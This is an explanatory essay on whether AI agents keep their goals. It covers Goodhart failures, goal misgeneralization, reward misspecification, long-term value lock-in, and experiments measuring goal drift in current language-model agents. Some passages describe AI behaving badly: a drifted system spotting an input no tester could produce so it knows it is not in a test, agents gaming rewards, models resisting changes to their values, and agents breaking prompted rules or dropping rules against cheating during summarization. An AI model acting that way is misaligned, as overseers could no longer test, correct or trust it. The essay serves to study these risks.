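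The jump in spending on fire protection from 50% to 99% isn't value drift, because the earlier agent would have made the same change if it had known about the drones. An overseer who saw the jump might still conclude that the agent had become obsessed with fires. A steady balance is also weak evidence that the agent's values haven't changed. All three agents split their resources evenly before the discovery, so the overseer wouldn't have noticed if one function had replaced another. She could learn more by offering the agent fire protection at half price, since the three functions would then devote 67%, 50% and 41% of spending to it. But this test may not show how the agent would behave at a hundredth of the price.

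### Weights that fit only familiar conditions

The designers may not know the right shape either. Suppose that logarithms are correct, but the designers have only seen forests with between 40 and 60 units of each kind of protection. In that range, the linear formula a/50 + b/50 plus a constant is never off by more than 0.05. When a unit of resources provides equal amounts of either protection, an agent with this formula scores an even split as high as any other. Once the drones arrive, it puts all its resources into them, because a unit of resources now provides a hundred units of fire protection or one of pest control. With no pest control, the beetles kill the oaks, and the true function gives a score of minus infinity because it contains log(0).

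This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes hard for the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In the mildest, an agent that picks the option with the highest score also tends to pick one whose score is too high by chance. If true values and errors follow bell curves of the same width, an option that scores 10 points above average is worth about 5 above average, so the agent still gains, but less than it expects.

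The straight-line formula fails in what Manheim and Garrabrant call the extremal way, because its highest scores lie outside the conditions in which anyone checked it. Here the formula was too simple, but a formula that is exactly right in familiar conditions can also fail where the world works differently. They give the example of wind speed, which changes with height differently near the ground and above the atmospheric boundary layer. Demski and Garrabrant add that extremal failures are harder to anticipate, since behaviour changes sharply as a system becomes more capable. A big price drop has a similar effect because it moves the agent far from familiar conditions in one step.

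The agent's own actions can also break the link between measure and goal. Someone who uses wind measurements to choose a site for windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. Other agents may break the link deliberately. If the forest agent paid people for dead beetles, some people might breed beetles to collect the reward, as people in colonial India supposedly did with cobras.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the harm this does depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Depending on the tail, extreme optimisation may only stop helping, or it may do damage.

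The agent may treat anything its formula leaves out even worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent that divides limited resources among several things people care about, using a formula that includes only some of them. The paper proves that if the agent settles on a final state, everything left out of the formula is at its lowest possible level. If any of those things were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources for something in the formula.

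One example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four levels can't add up to more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each level at 5. If diversity and well-being can fall to zero, an agent that counts only revenue and engagement will raise those two to about 7.1 each, for a total of about 14.1. The forest agent's formula doesn't mention streams, so nothing in it protects them once the agent discovers a use for the water.

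### When a means becomes an end

People sometimes come to value a means for its own sake. *If Anyone Builds It* describes someone who drives the same route to the grocery shop a hundred times, grows fond of it, and misses it after moving away. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls this "intrinsification" and considers it feasible in AI agents that keep adapting after training. If the forest agent came to value drones for their own sake, its final goals would have changed, and its earlier self would probably object. In theory, this can't happen to an agent that keeps its utility function separate from its estimates of usefulness, because successful drone flights would change only its estimate of how useful drones are. An agent that gets its values from training may not have this separation.

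Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent needed a key to open each chest and earned a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) notes that in most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys in themselves behaves much like one that values only chests. The two agents behave differently when there are 10 keys and 3 chests, just as the three utility functions differ only once the price changes.

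*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar experiment, in which an agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. The agent trained in games of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always about. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training in longer games, which included stretches without monsters, fixed the problem. But designers can't add a situation to the training if nobody has thought of it.

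More recent agents handle simple subgoals better. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model agent fetched the key it needed and reached its goal every time. But useless objects that resembled goals still influenced its path, perhaps because it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

None of these agents changed its goal after training. They had learned a goal that mixed means with ends, and new conditions exposed the mixture. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that even a slight mixture can be disastrous. Their model has three states, and with some numbers filled in it works like this:

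1. The agent waits, earning nothing, and has a 1% chance at each step of moving on to preparation.
2. Preparation costs 1 point. The agent can stay there or move on.
3. The goal earns 100 points, after which the agent goes back to waiting.

A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designers mistakenly award 1 point for preparation because it is useful, instead of charging 1. This reward is only one-hundredth as large as the reward for finishing. Under this scoring, a cycle earns 101 points, or 0.99 per step, but preparing forever earns 1 per step. So the agent never finishes, and its true score is −1 per step, the worst possible.

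The trap arises when the agent can reach its end only rarely but can repeat at will a means that uses up time or other resources. Marklund and colleagues cite a game-playing agent that stayed on the top rung of a ladder instead of going on to fetch a key, and a simulated racing boat that circled to hit the same targets without finishing a lap. The theorem is about reward functions that people get wrong, but the same calculation would apply to an agent that had somehow come to value a means slightly for its own sake.

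### Exploration

Exploration could easily become such a trap, since an agent can always look for something new but seldom finds anything that helps. An agent that valued discovery for its own sake might study beetles forever and never protect an oak. If it instead explores only when the information is worth the resources needed to get it, then how much it explores depends, again, on its utility function.

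Suppose that before the drones exist, a research project has a 10% chance of producing them. The agent with square roots would give up as many as 61 of its 100 units for that chance, the agent with logarithms up to 21, and the agent with reciprocals up to 7. With logarithms, the price drop would raise utility by log(100), and keeping a fraction f of the budget would lower it by 2 × log(1/f). The agent breaks even when 2 × log(1/f) = 0.1 × log(100), so f is about 0.79. If the project were certain to succeed, the three limits would be 98, 90 and 70 units.

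These calculations leave out possibilities the agent has never considered, so the share of resources it gives to exploration is partly a guess. Each discovery may also change how many resources other subgoals require, including further exploration.

Even an agent's growing skill can put it in a situation it hasn't learned to handle. Shah and colleagues placed an agent in a small simulated world where it earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. The agent kept learning as it acted, and the world was never reset. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became skilled, it usually cleared every tree, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. It never recovered in versions where trees couldn't regrow after the last one was gone.

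### Quotas, priorities and caps

Designers could try to protect the balance with a fixed rule. The table below shows the share of resources that each of five rules wastes when applied to the forest agent after the drones arrive. If a rule wastes 40%, an agent free to choose could do equally well with 60% of the resources.

| Rule | √a + √b | log(a) + log(b) | −1/a − 1/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota: spend half on each | 40% | 0% | 40% |
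| Strict priority: buy pest control only if more fire protection wouldn't help | 1% | everything | everything |
| Minimum first: buy 50 units of fire protection, then only pest control | 97% | 86% | 60% |
| Spending cap: at most 80% on either | 13% | 0% | 7% |
| Amount cap: at most 100 units of fire protection | 96% | 80% | 40% |

The agent with logarithms loses nothing under the quota, because it would have split its spending evenly anyway. The other two agents lose 40%, one because it wants more fire protection and the other because it wants more pest control.

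Strict priority does well with square roots only because it happens to favour fire protection, the subgoal that became cheap. If pest control had come first, the rule would have wasted 99%. With the other two functions, it loses the forest even at the old prices, because extra fire protection always helps a little and so the agent never spends anything on pest control. Setting a minimum avoids this, but 50 units of fire protection was sensible when it cost half the budget. It now costs half a unit of the budget, and the agent spends the other 99.5 on pest control, buying little of the cheap fire protection. The cap of 100 units goes out of date in the same way.

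Of these rules, the spending cap sacrifices the least if the designers don't know which function is right. It also limits the damage from bad weights. The agent with the straight-line formula would have spent everything on drones, but the cap holds it to 80%. If the logarithmic function is correct, the agent then wastes 20% of its resources instead of losing the forest.

All these rules depend on categories that a discovery can blur. If a drone can spot both fires and beetles, the agent has to decide which budget to count it against, and it may choose whichever gives it more freedom. An agent that can redesign itself may also remove the rule. With square roots, the agent can see that the quota wastes 40% of its resources, so it has a reason to delete the quota unless its utility function includes the quota.

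Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. The first is for the agent to keep everything its formula omits unchanged, so that any gain under a correctly weighted formula is a real gain. They concede that this is hard when the omitted things are many and unknown. The second is for people to update the formula regularly to cover whatever matters most at the time. In their model this guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the agent doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react.

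A temporary cap would give people time to react. After inventing the drones, the forest agent could raise spending on fire protection by five percentage points a year and check the forest each time. Going from 50% to 99% would take about ten years, a trivial delay for an agent that plans over a million years. But the checks help only if damage shows up while the agent can still undo it, and a forest may look healthy until the last few breeding trees are gone.

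## Could goals survive millions of years and interstellar distances?

An agent that raises its spending on drones by five points a year expects to still be running, with the same goal, when the results come in. That is a safe assumption over ten years, but over a million years its hardware will fail many times, it will learn things its designers never knew, and parts of it may be so far apart that messages take centuries to arrive. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the best-known case that goals could survive all this. It is about value lock-in, a state in which the values that govern the future have become very unlikely to change.

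### The case for institutions

The paper makes three claims, all on the condition that people have built AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human:

1. People could store very detailed values far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build institutions out of AI systems that would pursue those values competently until something outside stopped them, or until the values themselves called for stopping.
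3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

These claims are about what is feasible, and the paper says little about how likely anyone is to do it. An institution could start with only enough stability to last a few decades and use that time to learn how to last longer.

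The paper presents its arguments about storage and defence as solid. It presents the claim that the AI systems would stay faithful as less certain, because it has no argument that rules out every source of drift. Its most confident claim about duration is that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, since this would require no growth or new technology. Lasting a trillion years would require leaving Earth and might involve meeting aliens. Leaving aliens aside, the paper says a society that lasts a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, and it states with more confidence that the probability is at least 20%.

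No human institution has come close to lasting millions of years. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that this record is weak evidence about AI institutions, because the usual causes of collapse would be missing. A world government would have no foreign armies to defeat it. An institution could avoid military coups by replacing its soldiers with AI systems that share its goals. And because software doesn't age, an AI leader need not die and be replaced by a successor with different goals. Death may matter less than it seems, though. The paper cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged.

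New technology also changes values, as when farming drew people into larger groups and made hierarchy more useful. Such changes could continue until nothing important was left to invent. But the paper argues that an institution already far ahead of everyone else could stop any rival from using an invention to overtake it.

The paper discusses AI of roughly human ability because people understand that level better and because its argument doesn't depend on greater intelligence. The argument about storage applies equally to a single superintelligence, since the safety of stored data doesn't depend on who reads it. The argument about drift applies only in part, because it relies on AI systems checking one another.

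### Storing a goal for a billion years

Suppose the forest agent stores its goal and a snapshot of its original mind as a trillion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year. If the agent keeps only one copy, the average bit will flip a thousand times in a billion years, leaving only noise.

Now suppose the agent keeps several copies and compares them once a year. Where they disagree about a bit, it takes the majority value and corrects the others. With five copies, the agent loses the right value only if three or more copies of the same bit flip in the same year. If the flips are independent, the chance of this is about:

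10 × (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁷

The 10 is the number of ways to pick three copies out of five. A trillion bits over a billion years give 10²¹ chances for such a failure, so the agent should expect about 10,000 failures.

| Copies | Flips needed in one year | Expected failures in a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 billion |
| 5 | 3 | 10,000 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.035 |
| 9 | 5 | about one in ten million |

Each extra pair of copies divides the expected failures by roughly 300,000. Storage therefore gets safer much faster than it gets more expensive.

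Error-correcting codes can also repair damaged data, and they need less storage than full copies. Suppose the agent writes 10,000 bits in a square of 100 rows and 100 columns. For each row and column, it adds one bit that records whether the number of ones is odd or even. If one bit in the square flips, exactly one row and one column no longer match their records, and the flipped bit is where they cross. This takes 200 extra bits, compared with 20,000 for two more full copies. The square can repair only one error at a time, but engineers have much stronger codes. A theorem in information theory shows that for long enough messages, a small constant factor of extra storage can make the chance of an error as low as you like.

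A flipped bit during a calculation can spoil every later step, so the agent has to protect its thinking too. It can split the calculation into parts, run each part on several machines, and pass on the most common answer. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that the number of machines needed for each part grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. Going from a trillion operations to a trillion trillion would roughly double it.

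Larger accidents destroy whole copies at once. If each of five sites has a 0.1% chance of losing its copy on any given day, and the agent replaces lost copies within a day, it loses everything only if all five sites fail on the same day. Over a billion years, the chance of that is about 0.04%.

Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in, accepts this argument about storage but reports that nobody has worked explicitly on the question since. The mathematics is standard, so the main doubt is whether errors are independent. Suppose that once every hundred million years, on average, a fault in the repair program writes the same mistake into every copy. The agent should then expect ten such mistakes in a billion years, whether it has five copies or nine. Keeping the copies far apart protects them from earthquakes, but not from a bug in software that every site runs. Past a certain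 point, the agent would do better to run several differently written repair programs than to add more copies.

### When correct thinking changes the goal

Error correction does not catch changes that the machine makes while working as designed. If studying satellite images leads the forest agent to care about how green the forest looks, all nine copies of its updated mind will match, so the yearly vote will not correct the change.

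*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges this limit. Its main answer, described earlier, is to have fresh copies of the original mind judge each new case after different briefings, which might present the same evidence and arguments in different orders. For example, the forest agent might ask whether to replace its oaks with a fungus-proof tree. Half the copies could first see pictures of dying oaks, and the other half could first read about an introduced tree that smothered everything around it. If the first half approve and the rest refuse, the order of the briefing has decided the answer, and the copies would probably agree that it shouldn't have.

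Agreement among all the copies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share blind spots as well as values. For example, someone might argue that one engineered moss counts as 400 species because its cells contain 400 genomes. If the argument exploits a flaw in how the original mind thinks about categories, a hundred copies might all accept it, even if each received the information in a different order.

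The briefings also get longer. A copy that the agent wakes after a century needs to hear about a few new beetles, but after a million years it may have to learn several new sciences, and learning them would make it less like the original. If biologists have dropped the concept of species, the copy will face the same translation problem as the agent that woke it.

### Votes and resets

Majority voting protects well against random drift. If each of five judges has an independent 1% chance of reaching the wrong verdict, the majority will be wrong about once in 100,000 cases. With eleven judges, it will be wrong about once in two billion. But if every judge makes the same mistake in one case in a thousand, the majority will be wrong at least that often, however many judges there are.

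Identical judges with identical briefings would always agree, so *AGI and Lock-in* proposes judges with slightly different backgrounds. These differences make their mistakes more independent, but also give them more reasons to disagree in good faith. The paper also notes that a vote can't easily pick one plan from a vast number of possibilities. It suggests that a few systems propose plans and the institution adopts only those that most judges consider safe.

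The paper recommends frequent resets for routine work. A system that patrols for fires could return to a well-tested state every night, which would erase any drift from that day. The reset would also erase whatever the system had learned, so a research system that needs years of context can't reset so often.

Formation Research proposes restarts for almost the opposite purpose, to end a lock-in imposed by an AI. After a restart, the AI's goals would revert to an earlier version that no longer matched the state of the world. The two proposals are compatible, since a reset can preserve an agent's values while making it worse at acting on them.

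Formation Research adds that a built-in restart works only on a system that can't modify its own architecture. A superintelligence probably could, so it would reset itself only if it wanted to. While its original goal is intact, it has a good reason to want resets, because they protect that goal from drift. Once its goal has drifted, it has the same reason to protect the new goal, which the next reset would erase. The original agent would therefore have to put the reset mechanism beyond the reach of its later self, which may be much more capable.

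### Review by copies that know less

When a system can't reset often, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests having less experienced copies supervise it. For example, an AI might spend years researching a new gene-editing method, while copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve every new design. The copies might not know whether each step was the best one, but they could still block a catastrophe.

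Such reviewers may reject good decisions because a short summary makes them sound terrible. For example, "The agent is setting fire to the forest" accurately summarizes lighting small fires to protect the forest. According to the paper, the institution would need either a strict definition of a faithful summary or a very high bar for objecting. A high bar would reduce false alarms but also miss more real drift.

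The reviewers could also test the researcher by simulating important situations and watching what it does. But a system that had drifted might behave well until it saw something that no tester could produce. For example, if two prime numbers are large enough, nobody can work them out from their product, but anyone who is given them can check them by multiplying. A system could wait until it saw those primes and take them as proof that it wasn't in a test. The paper proposes putting a system under supervision whenever such an input appears, and using tools that read its internal computations. It suggests that an institution willing to pay for it could probably develop AI transparent enough for this.

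These checks work best when the reviewer is about as capable as the system it reviews, because it can then recognise a harmful plan. The paper assumes reviewers would normally be this capable. For building a stronger system, the paper proposes having several slightly weaker testers with more computing power check each of the new system's decisions. A superintelligence could upgrade itself in similarly small steps, with each version reviewing the next. But small approved changes can add up, as they did when the agent replaced one species a century. After enough upgrades, the original version might not understand the latest one well enough to object.

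### Refusing to look

If a question keeps dividing the copies, the institution can stop thinking about it. It would choose a suboptimal option that was clearly not catastrophic, and build weak AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it away from stronger systems. In the extreme, it could stop all philosophy, or even all technological progress. *AGI and Lock-in* observes that even incoherent values might last this way.

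The forest agent would find such a filter hard to build. A filter can easily catch an argument that has already caused trouble, but the agent also needs protection from arguments that nobody has made yet. A filter too simple to be persuaded by a dangerous argument may also be too simple to recognise one. Many engineering decisions also depend on philosophical ones. For example, the agent can't plan a backup for the forest without deciding whether a copy on another planet counts as the forest.

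The paper concludes that these methods together would more likely than not let an institution practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. That seems reasonable for human-level systems on Earth, which can always stagnate as a last resort, whether or not that is desirable. The odds look worse for a superintelligence that keeps exploring, because it meets more arguments that its original self couldn't follow and can stagnate only by giving up exploration.

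### Colonies that can't consult one another

The forest agent will need to leave Earth before the Sun destroys the planet, and distance will then limit how well the agent's parts can check one another. A colony at the star nearest the Sun would wait more than eight years for the answer to a question. A colony on the far side of the Milky Way might wait nearly 200,000 years, and one in the Andromeda galaxy about five million.

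*AGI and Lock-in* tentatively favors having one central source interpret a complex goal, as far as the speed of light allows. The institution could then devote substantial resources to getting each interpretation right, and a system that was unsure could ask the central source. If the institution's parts interpreted the goal separately, they might develop slightly different values and come into conflict. A central source could also fail or drift, so the paper suggests having several and settling their disagreements before anyone acts on the result.

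Distance also slows repair. If the nine copies in the earlier example were so far apart that the agent could compare them only once every thousand years, the expected number of failures would rise from one ten-millionth to about 126,000, because each copy would have a thousand times as long to go wrong between votes. Every colony therefore needs its own full set of copies.

A colony can also carry a copy of the original mind and consult it without waiting for a signal from home. But different colonies will have different experiences, so they will brief it differently. Suppose two colonies 500 light years apart both learn to manufacture oaks. One decides that a manufactured oak is an oak and replaces all its trees, while the other decides that it isn't and bans the technology. Each hears about the other's decision 500 years later. Neither colony's data has been corrupted, and the original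 goal never settled the question, so neither has clearly drifted. But they want incompatible things for the next planet they both reach.

The colonies could agree before setting out that the earliest decision on any question is binding. A colony that decided later would then have to undo centuries of work, and it might no longer want to. They could instead agree to do nothing irreversible until every colony has had a chance to object, but across a whole galaxy that could delay each decision by up to 200,000 years.

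According to *AGI and Lock-in*, the expansion of space will make it impossible to travel beyond the nearest few dozen galaxies in about 150 billion years. The paper points out that an institution in sole control of such a cluster would never again face outside interference. But it would also no longer be able to compare its interpretation of the goal with those in other clusters.

### Selection at the frontier

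Even if colonies rarely change their goals, competition between them could favour the few that do. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models settlers who spread from star to star. Each colony builds up resources and then launches "seeds" towards new stars, and the first seed to reach a star keeps it. At the very front, where nearly every star is still empty, the expected number of new colonies that each colony founds is:

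G = R ÷ (C × A)

R is the resources the colony has when it launches, minus those used for the launch facility. C is the resources needed for one more seed, and A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the journey.

Suppose a colony waits until R is 1,000, with C at 1 and A at 100. It can then expect to found ten new colonies. If it had left when R was 100, it would have founded one, but its descendants would have been ahead of everyone who waited. As long as G is above 1 at the front, some settlers can pull ahead by leaving sooner. In the long run, the front therefore consists of lineages that move as fast as they can while only just replacing themselves. A colony that stays longer to grow falls behind, and others take the stars it was heading for.

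Hanson says the model applies only if colonists' values vary or can change, colonies are free to act on those values, and nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star. The process must also run long enough for selection to determine what happens at the colonization front.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how long that might take. Suppose one colony in a trillion has a variant goal that makes its lineage grow 1% faster per generation than the rest. After n generations, the ratio of variants to ordinary colonies is:

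10⁻¹² × 1.01ⁿ

This reaches 1 when n = ln(10¹²) ÷ ln(1.01), or after about 2,800 generations. With a 10% advantage, it would take about 290.

If settlers travel five light years at a time, 2,800 generations take them 14,000 light years, roughly a seventh of the way across the Milky Way, so selection would have plenty of time to act within one galaxy. But *Space races*, a paper on how quickly a civilisation could settle the universe, points out that Hanson's short journeys are only one option, and that settlers who travel much further at a time go through few generations. The essay *Relativistic Colonization* describes Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for a single solar system to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe then copies itself and sends probes to every star in its galaxy. If this took three generations, the variant would grow from 1 in a trillion to only 1.03 in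 a trillion.

The agent could also suppress variants. Good error correction would make accidental changes to the stored goal extremely rare, and colonies could inspect one another for changes that arose in other ways. If variants had a 1% advantage in each generation, removing about 1% of them per generation would cancel it, since 1.01 × 0.99 is just under 1. Inspection would be hardest at the expansion front, where warnings would travel only slightly faster than the probes they concern. Hanson (2008) similarly writes that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

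Selection also can't favour one goal over another while both lead to the same behaviour. The forest agent's probes could expand as fast as possible and start growing forests only once there were no empty stars left to reach. Until then, they would compete almost as well as probes whose only goal was to expand. Their instructions about forests might add only a tiny fraction to the data that any probe has to carry. If this extra load slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. The expansion of the universe limits how far any probe can ever go, so the gap would never grow large enough to matter.

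This plan would make it hard to check whether the probes had kept their goal. For billions of years, a probe that still meant to plant trees would behave the same as one that had come to care only about expansion. An overseer watching their behavior could tell them apart only when the time came to plant trees.

### Probes that get worse at copying themselves

*Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) argues that self-replicating probes could break down over the generations "without a single bit being changed" in their computers. No machine cuts, welds or measures with perfect accuracy, so a slightly inaccurate factory builds a slightly worse one, which in turn builds one that is worse still.

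Living cells have a similar problem, because ribosomes, the structures that make proteins, are partly made of protein. If ribosomes are accurate enough, their error rate stabilizes over generations. Below a critical accuracy, errors build up until the cell can no longer make working proteins.

Kowald illustrates the danger with a toy model in which each generation of probes keeps 95% of the previous generation's function:

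S(n) = 0.95ⁿ

Probes take longer to copy themselves as S falls, and they stop copying when S drops below 0.1, at generation 45. With stars five light years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light years. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years but need another 114,000 years for the next 100.

Kowald assumes that errors accumulate and models what would happen if they did. He accepts that engineers could in principle build a probe accurate enough to escape the problem, but argues that they would have no motive, because they would live for a few thousand years at most and a less accurate probe copies itself sooner. An agent that plans over millions of years does have a motive. It also has methods, since a copy can be more accurate than the tools that made it. Machinists, for instance, make very flat metal plates by rubbing three rough ones against each other in turn. In a competition,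 less accurate probes would lead at first but then stop, after 225 light years in Kowald's example, and more accurate ones could overtake them.

Declining machinery could still harm a goal long before the probes stopped working. A probe with poor sensors might mistake some other tree for an oak, even with a perfect species list in its memory. A worn factory could also make all nine memory units for a new colony with the same defect, so that they failed together and gave the goal little more protection than a single unit would.

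## How stable are the goals of current AI agents?

The overseer of those probes would wait billions of years to learn whether they still had the goal of planting trees. Researchers can run a much smaller version of her test on today's AI agents, some of which work alone for hours. A typical agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) connected to tools that let it run code or send emails.

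Such an agent gets its goals from two places. Training gives the model some general values, such as helpfulness and care with private data, and stores them in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Whoever deploys the agent then adds a specific goal in a prompt, often a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions at the start of the context. The context is the text the model reads, and it grows as the agent works. In the experiments below, the weights stay the same throughout a run, so any change in the agent's behavior comes from its context or from chance.

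Researchers call it "goal drift" when an agent departs from the goal in its prompt. The term describes behavior, so it covers more than value drift as defined earlier. An agent might depart from its goal because it copied a habit, misread an instruction, or learned something that justified the change.

### Drift under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The system prompt gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Each quarter, the agent saw new prices and could buy and sell stocks. Some stocks suited its goal and others suited a rival goal, such as profit. Emails from unhappy stakeholders and news about more successful funds pushed the agent towards the rival goal without telling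 it to switch.

The drift score compares each run with a baseline run without that pressure. If the agent put 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks in the baseline but only 60% under pressure, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 1 means complete drift. The researchers ran each setting with 20 random seeds and averaged the results.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted. Their drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 with the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 with the profit goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from profit, with scores above 0.9. The drift from profit might reflect the models' own preferences, but the messages about the environment may also have been more persuasive. The drift nearly disappeared when a few sentences were added to the prompt telling the agent that this was its only goal.

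In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then go back to cutting emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the profit phase had lasted 64 steps and over 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Models tended to fail more by inaction than by action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost entirely the right stocks but kept many of the old ones. This looks a little like a means becoming an end, though an agent could also keep old stocks without caring about profit.

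To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token, which kept the system prompt just as far back in the context. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the prompt was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's past replies with gibberish, drift increased with the number of gibberish replies. This suggests that the models were imitating their own earlier behaviour, but the explanation is tentative because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

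### Inheriting another agent's drift

If agents imitate what they find in their context, they might also imitate somebody else's drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with newer models in the same simulated fund, using ten seeds per experiment. Their score depends only on how the agent currently divides its budget, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero:

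drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned investment − misaligned investment) ÷ total budget

An agent scores 0 if it invests everything in line with its goal, 0.5 if it splits its budget evenly, and 1 if it invests everything in the rival goal.

The newer models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. Under direct pressure to abandon profit, all of them showed no or almost no goal drift over 30 steps. The researchers then gave them the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and let them manage the fund for ten more steps with the instruction to maximise profit still in the system prompt.

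Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model continued the drift and generally made it worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. When the inherited history included a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had.

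The goal remained intact in the system prompt in all these runs. However, GPT-5-mini recovered reliably only when the prompt made explicit that the budget included stocks the fund already held, so part of the measured drift came from an ambiguous instruction.

A quick test of obedience to the system prompt didn't predict which models would resist drift. When Menon and colleagues gave the agents one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it was among the models most prone to inherit drift. Drift also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered fully from an inherited history, but that experiment used only five seeds and involved simpler decisions.

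These results suggest a problem with the resets that *AGI and Lock-in* recommends. A reset copy needs to know what has happened since its saved state, and if it learns this from the drifted system's records, it may inherit the drift. A more capable system might read those records more critically, as GPT-5.1 did, but the institution would have to test whether it does.

### Prompted goals against trained values

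In the fund, it was unclear whether the models had their own preference between profit and emissions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) chose conflicts in which training probably favours one side. They tested GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 on three pairs of values: usefulness of data against privacy, convenience against security, and efficiency against security.

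In each run, the agent completed 12 programming tasks in random order under a rule that favoured one value of the pair. For example, the rule might require the agent to write passwords directly into the code, which is convenient for testing but insecure. In half the conditions, the code's comments included arguments for the other value. The researchers ran each condition ten times and used an automatic text search to check whether the agent had followed the rule.

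GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 increasingly broke the convenience rule when comments argued for security, but rarely broke a security rule when comments argued for convenience. When efficiency conflicted with security, GPT-5 mini followed the efficiency rule at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. The other two models hardly drifted on that pair. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted in the opposite direction, away from privacy, and exported personal records without anonymising them after comments said the full data was more useful.

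The text search couldn't distinguish deliberate violations from mistakes, so the researchers used another language model to look for deliberate ones. That model didn't confirm that the violations of the convenience rule that occurred without any pressure were deliberate, so they may have been ordinary mistakes.

If training did make GPT-5 mini value security, that value stayed stable in these runs while the prompted rule did not. A measurement of "goal drift" can therefore reflect a model prioritizing one goal over another, with neither goal changing. A stable trained value may also be a problem for an operator who has a good reason to override it. Training may even lead a model to defend its values. Arike and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values without being prompted to.

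These experiments show how models behave over a few hours when a prompt conflicts with their trained values. None of them retrained a model and measured its values afterward, so they don't show whether those values would last through the next round of training.

### Rules that disappear from a summary

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's context approaches that limit, the software around the model usually has the model summarize the text, discards the original and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. It can damage the specification, because a rule that exists only in the context is lost if the summary omits it.

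*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tracked this loss in agents that had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. The instructions contained three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Another language model checked which rules each summary left out. The last column below shows what would happen if every summary lost the same fraction of the remaining rules as the first.

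| Summaries so far | Rules missing, out of 3 | Rules missing at a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1.93 | 2.92 |
| 15 | 2.41 | 2.99 |
| 30 | 2.65 | 3.00 |

The rules disappeared more slowly than they would at a constant rate, probably because the models differ. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked 2.73 of the three rules, while Claude Opus 4.6's lacked 0.51. Few runs lasted long enough to produce 30 summaries, so the last row is less reliable.

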